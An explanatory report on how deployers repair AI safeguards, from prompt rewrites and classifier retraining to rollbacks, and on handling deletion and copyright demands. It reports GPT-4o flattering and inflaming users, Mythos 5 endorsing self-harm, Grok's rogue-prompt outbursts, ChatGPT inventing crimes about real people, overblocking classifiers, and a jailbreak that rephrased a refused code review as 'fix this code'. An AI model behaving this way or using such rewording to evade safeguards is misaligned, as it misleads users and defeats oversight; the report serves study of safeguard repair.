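When an audit or appeal reveals a fault, the deployer has to decide which part of the system to change. The table lists the repairs from fastest to slowest. The times include the time people took to notice the fault and agree on what to do, so they overstate how long the technical work took.

| Repair | Dated case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the system prompt | OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | Two days after the faulty release |
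| Change a threshold or blocklist | No public case with dates | Probably hours |
| Return to the previous model | OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | Begun three days after the release, and took about a day |
| Retrain a classifier | Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, June 2026 | 18 days after the government's order |
| Retrain a classifier on new rules | Fable 5's biology classifier, August 2026 | Two months after launch |
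| Train the model further | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | About three months, with mixed results |
| Repeat the pretraining | No public case | Until the next model |

A filter's threshold is a single number, so it should be as quick to change as a prompt. If the deployer has kept recent scores, it can calculate how many requests a new threshold would have blocked before changing it. Developers probably adjust these settings without announcing it, which would explain the lack of a dated example. The closest is the hidden limit on AI research in Fable 5, which Anthropic had replaced with a visible fallback by the second day after launch.

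A deployer can use a fast repair while it prepares a slower one. Suppose a gap lets through 40 harmful answers a day, and a retrained classifier will close it in 18 days. With no other repair, the system will give 720 harmful answers in that time. A new system prompt that stops 60% of them from the second day would reduce the total to 312, even though it would be a poor repair by itself.

### OpenAI withdraws a model update

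On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier model the next day. The Decoder (2025) reported that by Tuesday free users had the old version back and paying users were due to get it within hours.

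The update made the model flatter users because OpenAI had relied too heavily in training on thumbs-up ratings, which people tend to give when an answer pleases them. A misuse classifier would have been little help, because a flattering answer usually contains nothing that a policy forbids. OpenAI also couldn't find the flattery in the weights and delete it. It still had the earlier weights, so it could undo the whole update, but that would also undo any improvements.

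OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Automated evaluations and a small user trial both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. Willison (2025) compared the company's account of this personality bug to a good report on a service outage.

### Repairing a model with its instructions

Anthropic found a fault in Mythos 5's behaviour before release and used the system prompt to reduce it. Anthropic's testers simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm and counted those in which the model responded appropriately throughout.

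| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 70% | Not offered there |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Mythos 5 | 54% | Not offered there |
| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |

The Mythos 5 and Fable 5 API scores have margins of error of ±14 points, which suggests about 50 conversations per model. The drop from Mythos Preview's 70% to Mythos 5's 54% could therefore be due to chance, though experts who read the conversations also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker. The rise from 58% to 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

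Mythos 5 had begun to suggest substitutes for self-harm more often, a practice that clinicians dispute, and to introduce diagnoses, such as depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. The new prompt made both less frequent. It only partly reduced answers that supported a user's wish to avoid professional help, and it had less effect on answers agreeing that self-harm was an effective way to cope. Anthropic said it would consider addressing this last fault in training for later models.

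This repair applied only to Anthropic's own app. A company that builds a support service on the API gets the model without those instructions and has to write and test its own. The prompt also caused a few unnecessary refusals. On claude.ai, Fable 5 refused 0.45% of harmless questions about self-harm, compared with none on the API.

Three months later, Anthropic reported that, across all the subjects it tested, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The claude.ai system prompt again improved the results. These findings don't establish whether training fixed the self-harm faults in particular, but they do show that Anthropic still needed the prompt.

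A bad instruction can reach users as quickly as a good one. In May 2025, someone at xAI made an unapproved change to the system prompt that its chatbot Grok used for replies on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It then published Grok's prompts and promised extra checks on employees' changes and a 24-hour monitoring team.

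### Three days of Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a classifier followed a test by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They gave Fable 5 open-source programs with known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches. Katie Moussouris, Luta Security's chief executive, describes the test in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's paper.

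Amazon told Anthropic about the technique. On 11 June 2026, two days after Fable 5's launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day.

The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but no details of the threat.

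At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

In ninety minutes, a developer can rewrite a prompt, change a threshold or turn a model off, but can't retrain a classifier. The faster options were poorly suited to this problem. A blocklist containing "fix this code" would have blocked requests from a huge number of programmers, and an attacker could have evaded it by typing "repair this file". A stricter threshold would have blocked many other coding requests with similar scores.

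Anthropic therefore worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being unavailable for more than two weeks. It had been available for about three days before the suspension.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how often a differently worded request for the same help would succeed. Anthropic also said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The size of that increase matters more than the block rate to a company that uses Fable 5 mainly to write software.

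Some of the delay in any repair comes before the engineering starts. After the suspension, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards so that officials could test them.

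### Whether the safeguard had failed

Moussouris thought there had been no failure. Defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it works. She wrote that this "is not a guardrail bypass" and told The Atlantic that it was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also said Anthropic wasn't paying her.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could review code for flaws in much the same way (Kahn, 2026, *Fix this code*).

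Anthropic agreed that the technique was harmless but was less definite about what to call it. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a "narrow potential jailbreak" that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company argued that if that were grounds for a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. By the end of June, it was calling the behaviour a borderline case that the classifiers blocked only as part of their safety margin.

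The administration objected partly to how Anthropic had responded. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

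Officials also regarded Mythos as more dangerous than any other model on the market. If they were right, showing that weaker models can find the same flaws addresses only part of their concern. A change of wording that gets past the classifier for an easy flaw might also work for one that only a Mythos-class model can find. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, so the accounts of their work don't show whether the technique would work for harder ones. Anthropic said only that the reported technique hadn't exposed any abilities unique to Mythos.

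The list of cybersecurity rules that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return helps to explain the disagreement, because Amazon's exercise touched three of its categories:

- Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign, and the classifiers aren't meant to block it.
- Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk, but the classifiers still block a large share of such requests as a margin.
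- Developing exploits is high-risk, and the classifiers are meant to block it.

A script that proves a patch works may have to trigger the flaw in the unpatched program. That could be why Moussouris described scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic said the model had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Under a strict reading of the rules, the classifier probably should have blocked that code, but the harm from missing it was trivial because every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

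The classifier was at least inconsistent, because it blocked requests to review the code but allowed requests to fix it. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the block protected very little. Anthropic could remove the inconsistency by blocking more or by allowing more. It blocked more in July, then allowed more in September, when Fable 5.1's new rules let users look for vulnerabilities. It still sends requests for exploits, penetration tests and scans of compiled programs to an Opus model. Within three months of the suspension, Anthropic permitted Fable 5.1 to do most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

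Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first prediction, at least for the exact technique, while Anthropic's admission about routine coding supports the second. In July, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* added that most affected organisations would never qualify for Mythos, so they would be left with the weaker fallback.

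### The biology rules in August

Anthropic's revision of 7 August addressed a classifier that blocked too much. A quick threshold change would have let through harmful requests along with harmless ones. Anthropic instead spent several weeks rewriting the rules, with comments from internal and external experts. It then retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It gave no rate of missed harmful requests before or after the change, and that rate can't be calculated from the 85% reduction in requests sent to the weaker model. Suppose the old classifier sent 10,000 requests to the weaker model, 50 of them harmful, and the new one sends 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 50 harmful requests or only 30. If they include only 30,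 the other 20 now reach Fable 5.

Anthropic has also described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said that biology fallbacks had fallen by 85% across its products. In September, it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if such questions caused nearly all the fallbacks, but a working biologist can't tell from either description how much had changed for professional questions.

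A developer could run the old and new classifiers on the same private set of harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish both miss rates. Without revealing the requests, this would let customers and regulators see whether the improvement came from a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one.

### Repairs that wait for the next model

Further training can change behavior that a prompt can't, but developers usually save such changes for a scheduled update. The version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had five major updates in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Mythos 5.1 came out about 12 weeks after Mythos 5. Further training can also introduce a new fault while removing an old one, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did.

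No developer has publicly reported retraining a released model from scratch to close a gap in its data filter. With open weights, any fix reaches only the people who download the new version, and attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

Safeguards outside the weights are therefore faster to update, but only for the deployer that controls them. A company using Fable 5 through the API could rewrite its own system prompt in June, but it had to wait for Anthropic to retrain the classifier and for the government to allow the model back.

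### A checklist for changing a safeguard

The same four precautions apply to a new prompt, threshold, classifier or set of weights.

1. Run regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Send the same saved requests, harmful and harmless, through the old and new versions, and read every case where the result differs. Two classifiers can each catch 950 of 1,000 attacks and miss different ones, so equal scores can hide a new gap. The saved set should include every attack that has ever succeeded. It should also cover behaviour such as flattery, since OpenAI concluded that developers should test for such faults as they would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). If experienced testers say that something feels wrong, the deployer should find out why before release, even if the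 scores look good.

2. Release the change in stages. If false blocks double from 0.05% to 0.10%, a trial on 20,000 requests should produce about 20 instead of 10, which is enough to prompt a closer look. The trial is nearly useless for finding missed attacks. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, there is an 82% chance that the 20,000 contain none at all, so only the saved attacks can test for misses. Stages also give customers time to adapt. In September, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, a trick that people had used to copy its abilities. Existing accounts will face the same limit only with future models.

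3. Prepare the rollback before the release. Keep the old version ready to run, and decide in advance which measurements would bring it back. It helps to be able to reverse one part at a time, because an old version brings its old gaps with it. Restoring Fable 5's June classifier would have ended the extra false blocks in coding, but it would also have reopened the route that Amazon reported. A company that builds on somebody else's model needs a second model ready as well. Anthropic's other models kept running throughout the suspension, so a customer whose software could switch to Opus 4.8 lost some quality but not the whole service.

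4. Keep a version record that gives the date of each change, the reason for it, the test results and the person who approved it. A model's name isn't enough. Fable 5 had at least four sets of safeguards in its first two months: the launch version, the one with the visible limit on AI research, the one with the July cybersecurity classifier and the one with the August biology classifier. A customer who measured false blocks in June would have had to measure them again in August, although the product was still called Fable 5.

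## Answering demands to delete personal data or copyrighted text

A deployer that blocks weapons advice only has to control what users receive. But someone who demands the deletion of personal data, or sues over copied lyrics, may also object to how the developer trained the model or to what its weights still contain, and even a perfect output filter wouldn't settle those objections.

Suppose a songwriter finds that a chatbot can recite one of her songs. She could be asking for any of three things:

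- Removing the song's influence, so that the weights are as they would have been if the song had never been in the training data.
- Preventing reproduction, so that no user gets the lyrics back word for word.
- Preventing similar output, which also rules out close imitations. In a privacy case, this would mean stopping the same claim about a person in any wording.

The experts in Gray and Smith's summary would check for exact matches if the concern is copied text, and for the underlying fact in any wording if the concern is privacy. Neither test shows whether a particular song influenced the weights. An auditor needs records of the training data to determine that.

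### Why deletion and suppression can't replace each other

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies and lawmakers often confuse removing data from a model with suppressing its output. Computer scientists and lawyers contributed to the paper.

Suppressing information doesn't amount to deleting it, because the information can stay in the weights. If a law requires a company to take a record out of the training data, the company can't comply by adding an output filter, however well the filter works. Most unlearning methods don't clearly meet the requirement either, since they change the weights without guaranteeing that the record's influence is gone.

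Deleting data from a model doesn't control what it outputs, because models generalise. A model retrained without a certain phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like and could produce that one. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training images all had Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse artwork, but it included people's own photographs showing the character. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model drew something that a court might well consider too similar to the character.

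Someone also has to decide how much to delete. A request to remove a woman's photographs could cover only her portraits, or also family pictures and crowd scenes with her in the background. The model can still reconstruct what she wanted gone if too little is removed, but removing too much deletes other people's data.

To block a phone number, the operator of an output filter has to keep a copy of it, even though someone asked the company to delete that number. Storing the list of blocked entries in scrambled form helps a little, but anyone who obtains the list and knows the scrambling method can scramble every likely name or number the same way and look for matches.

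### A conviction that never happened

In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, found that ChatGPT's answers described him as having been imprisoned for bribery. He had reported the bribery, which took place at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, and prosecutors never charged him. OpenAI hasn't published the training text behind the answers, but the most likely explanation is that the model had learned that Hood was connected with the affair and that people connected with it faced prosecution, and wrongly combined the two.

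Researchers use the term "latent information" for information that no single document states but that a model can work out from several. In Gray and Smith's example, a dataset mentions Lucy's plan to visit John on Saturday in one place and John's home in Washington in another. A model could infer that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday. The false conclusion in Hood's case probably arose the same way.

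If so, there was no false record to delete. OpenAI could have removed every document that mentioned Hood, but that would also have removed the true account of what he did. A user could then have typed that Hood was involved in the bribery case and asked about his sentence. That prompt would have restored the connection, and the model would have had less information to contradict it. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model retrained without a person's records still guesses that person's health from similar people's records and details in the prompt.

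A filter that looks for copied text would have had nothing to compare the answer with. A filter on the name "Brian Hood" would have blocked the false statement, but also the true story and anything about other people with that name. A classifier that looked for his name together with a claim of a conviction would have blocked less legitimate text. But it could have missed an answer that called him only "the mayor", and the association between him and a conviction would have remained in the weights.

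Correction suits this complaint better than deletion or blocking. If the software gives the model a reliable article about the case before it answers, the model can usually get the facts right. Some privacy laws, including Virginia's, give people a right to correction as well as deletion. Correction doesn't help someone who wants the model to contain nothing about them.

### Names that ChatGPT wouldn't write

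OpenAI seems to have dealt with Hood's case by filtering his name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found that other names had the same effect, including Hood's and that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a harassment allegation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and lifted that block within days. The blocks on Hood and Turley were still in place in early December.

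The filter ended the whole answer, which let outsiders interfere with ChatGPT. The engineer Riley Goodside put "David Mayer" in faint type in an image, and ChatGPT broke off while processing it. Anyone could have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a web page by hiding the name there. A filter that removed only the sentence with the name, or replaced the answer with a short explanation, would have been harder to abuse.

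### European complaints and the regulators' positions

In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

A complaint in Norway followed in March 2025, after ChatGPT wrote that a man there had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The story was invented, but it contained his full name and some true details of his life. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT stopped repeating the claim once it could search the web, but argued that the false information might still be in the model. Norway's regulator passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about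 individuals*.

Jansen also says that whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data depends on whether it looks factual or fictional. A short story in which a real neighbour robs a bank might fall outside the law, but the same robbery in an answer to "Who is my neighbour?" would much more likely be covered. The deployer therefore needs to see the prompt as well as the disputed sentence.

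European regulators haven't agreed on whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores none, so people's data rights apply only to the system's inputs and outputs. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took the stricter view in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, through attacks or ordinary queries, is insignificant. Otherwise, data protection law can apply to the model itself, and a regulator can order its deletion in serious cases.

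In February 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, advised retraining where that is proportionate and accepted output filters where it isn't. It said filters should preferably apply general rules against revealing personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained, as ChatGPT did in 2024.

The law may change. noyb's article *AI* describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the presidency of the EU Council until the end of 2026. According to noyb, which is campaigning against the proposal, it would put AI companies' interest in profit above people's data protection rights.

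### Song lyrics in court

An agreement about a model's output can leave a dispute about its training unresolved. Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced their lyrics and that Anthropic had trained on them without permission. In January 2025, a federal judge in California approved an agreement that Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. The publishers could report failures, which Anthropic would have to investigate. The agreement didn't cover training, and in March 2025 the judge declined to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued.

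GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025, the court granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

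The court found two infringements, one in the output and one in the storage of the lyrics in the model's parameters (CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*). EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception does not cover training that leads to memorisation (De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*). On this reasoning, a filter that blocked all nine songs would end only the infringement in the output. OpenAI would also need a licence or a model without the lyrics. GEMA has said it wants licence fees, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so payment could settle a dispute of this kind without changing the weights.

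The ruling isn't final. OpenAI announced an appeal (Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*). It was still pending on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a second case in the same court, against Suno, which makes a music generator (*KI-Urteil* (2026)). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges again treated memorisation in the model as copying and compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also discards some of the original. The Suno judgment wasn't final either.

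England's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025. It found that the model's weights had never contained an infringing copy (*Lost in (incidental) memorization*). The two courts considered different models and different evidence of copying, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The comparison with a JPEG is weaker for some works than for others, because a JPEG always opens as the same picture while a model produces text with a certain probability. If a model gives each correct token of a 50-token verse a probability p, the chance that it recites the whole verse in one attempt is

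p⁵⁰

With p = 0.99, the chance of getting the verse is about 61% per attempt, so almost any user who asks will soon get it. With p = 0.9, the chance is about 0.5%, or one attempt in 190. With p = 0.5, it is less than one in a trillion, and it would be odd to say that the weights store the verse. Whether the weights contain a song is therefore a matter of degree, and a court has to choose how easy extraction must be before they count as a copy.

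Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They consider this result unsatisfying as policy. More than 100 lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending in the US. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of them, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

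If that prediction is right, it isn't obvious whether a filter counts. A developer that keeps its weights private could argue that nobody can easily extract a song through the filter, but someone who publishes the weights couldn't make that argument.

The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. The Munich judges had pointed to a pending Hungarian case, *Like Company v Google*, in which it would clarify the rules. But on 3 November 2026, the court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Szpunar does say in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that training involves copying protected works.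 His opinion doesn't bind the judges.

The questions he thinks the court should answer concern articles that Gemini fetches from the web while responding to a prompt. He concludes that reusing these articles can infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* presents this as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. Retraining would not affect retrieved text, because it was never in the weights. The deployer can stop fetching from a publisher's site or limit how much of an article the model may quote.

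### Answering one request

A deployer should therefore first find out where the disputed text comes from. It can switch off web search, stored memories and its own databases, then ask the same question several times. If the text disappears, it probably came from one of those sources, and deleting it there is quick, inexpensive and complete. If the text keeps appearing, it probably comes from the weights, and the deployer has to choose among an output filter, unlearning and exclusion from the next training run.

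For a single request about what users see, an output filter is the obvious choice because it is quick to add and to undo. It can also apply in some countries and not others, whereas a weight edit applies everywhere unless the deployer runs two models. This matters in privacy law because the EU's highest court held in 2019 that Google had to remove certain search results from its European versions but not worldwide. Bogen and colleagues consider output suppression the closest equivalent of that remedy for a language model.

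Unlearning is hard to justify for one person's request, since the developer would have to retest the model and relearning could still bring the information back. The experts at Gray and Smith's meeting in July 2025 agreed that developers weren't routinely using unlearning and mostly relied on suppression filters. One expert objected that users can jailbreak filters, so what a model stores should matter even if the model rarely outputs it.

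If the person objects to the use of their data in training, a filter is only a stopgap. The developer can exclude the record from the next training run, but the person may wait a long time for the new model. Suppose a developer finalizes its training data once a year and needs four months to train and test the model. A person whose request arrives at a random time waits an average of six months for the next dataset and four more for the model. EU law normally requires an answer to a deletion request within one month, extendable by two more, and California law gives businesses 45 days, extendable to 90. Both laws have exceptions, but a developer can't assume that a ten-month wait falls under one.

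Retraining a model early to satisfy one request would be very expensive. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, which would cost $6.3 million at the illustrative rate of $3 per GPU-hour used earlier.

### Answering ten thousand

If a developer handles 10,000 requests in one batch, the same retraining run costs $630 per request. That is still a large bill, but a regulator could reasonably expect a rich company to consider it. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the main extra cost is finding the records.

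Finding all the text to remove can take considerable work. Staff can search by hand for one person's address in all its usual spellings, but finding the addresses of 10,000 people requires an automated search, which will miss some records and remove others by mistake. Song lyrics are even harder to find, because thousands of fan sites copy and misquote them. Gray and Smith's experts thought a classifier could find every passage of the first *Harry Potter* book in a training set, but doubted that anyone could do this for every book. They also said developers might resist batching because removing a lot of text at once can make the model worse, and because developers may increasingly update an old base model instead of training a new one from scratch.

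A filter that blocks listed names wrongly blocks more answers as the list grows. Suppose each name appears in one of every two million answers, and nine times out of ten it refers to somebody else with the same name. Over ten million answers, a filter with one name blocks about five, and a filter with 10,000 names blocks about 50,000. About 45,000 of those concern the wrong person, which is 0.45% of all answers and nine times the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers. At this volume, a general rule works better, such as refusing to state a private person's address or criminal record without a reliable source. It also protects people who never complained, and doesn't require the operator to keep a list of complainants.

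Unlearning becomes more practical as deletion requests increase, because one run can cover 10,000 people's records. But if it works for 95% of them, the model still contains information about 500 people, and the developer has to test every record to find out which ones remain. Unlearning is most useful where compliance with the law depends on how easily someone can extract the material, since the developer can measure that before and after the run.

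| What the law requires | Best answer to one request | Best answer to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Users must not receive the text or claim | A narrow output filter, or a correction if the claim is false | A general rule enforced by a classifier, with exclusion from the next run as support |
| Nobody can easily extract it from the model | A filter at once, then unlearning if extraction tests show that the filter isn't enough | One combined unlearning run with tests on every record, then exclusion |
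| The model must not contain it, or the developer must not have trained on it | Exclusion from the next run, with a filter until then; for copyright, a licence may be cheaper | Early retraining, licences for copyrighted works, or withdrawing the model |

The bottom row is hardest for companies that didn't train the model. A business that uses an API can delete the person's data from its own logs and databases, filter its own product and forward the request to the developer, but it can't carry out the rest. A company that hosts open weights faces more legal risk because, under the Munich court's reasoning, it may be storing copies of the lyrics on its own servers. Härting, a German law firm, warns that rights holders can also seek injunctions and damages from companies that use AI systems.

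A developer that expects many requests can make retraining cheaper by planning the order of its training data. Gray and Smith's experts suggested starting with material that nobody is likely to dispute and saving a copy of the weights before adding the rest. If the disputed material enters only in the last 5% of training, the developer can repeat that part from the saved copy for about $315,000 in the example, or $31.50 per request. This works only if the earlier 95% is free of the disputed material, which is hard to ensure when names and lyrics are scattered across the web.
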